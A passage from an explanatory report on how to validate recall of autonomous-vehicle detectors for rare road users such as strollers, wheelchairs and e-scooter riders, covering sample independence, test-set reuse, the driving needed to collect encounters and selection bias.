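The examples must be independent, so repeated frames of the same stroller can't be counted separately. Fifty-nine boxes in nuScenes could come from just two strollers. If the dataset contains only 27 different strollers, the minimum calculated earlier, even detecting every one couldn't show 95% recall. The sample must also resemble the operating area, and the statistics don't help with that. One person interviewed by Heyn and colleagues asked how a team could know that it had covered "enough variety" of children, and the researchers found no common measure of variety.

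A frozen test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a detector on the same 59 riders, and each version has a true recall of exactly 95%. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one version finds all 59 would be about 63%. Real versions share many errors, which lowers the figure, but a team that keeps the version with the best score still overstates its recall, so the final test needs riders that weren't used to choose the version.

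Collecting a fresh sample of rare objects takes a lot of driving. If a car meets a certain type once every 100,000 miles, 59 encounters take about 6 million miles. Waymo's fleet, at its 2025 rate of 2 million miles a week, would need three weeks, and a test fleet that covers 20,000 miles a week would need more than five years. Staged encounters are faster, but they tend to reuse the same few objects, as the Montréal study did with its three wheelchairs. The team also has to find the encounters in the recordings without relying on the detector under test. If it searches the detector's output for e-scooter riders, the sample leaves out every rider the detector missed, and the detector's measured recall is 100%.
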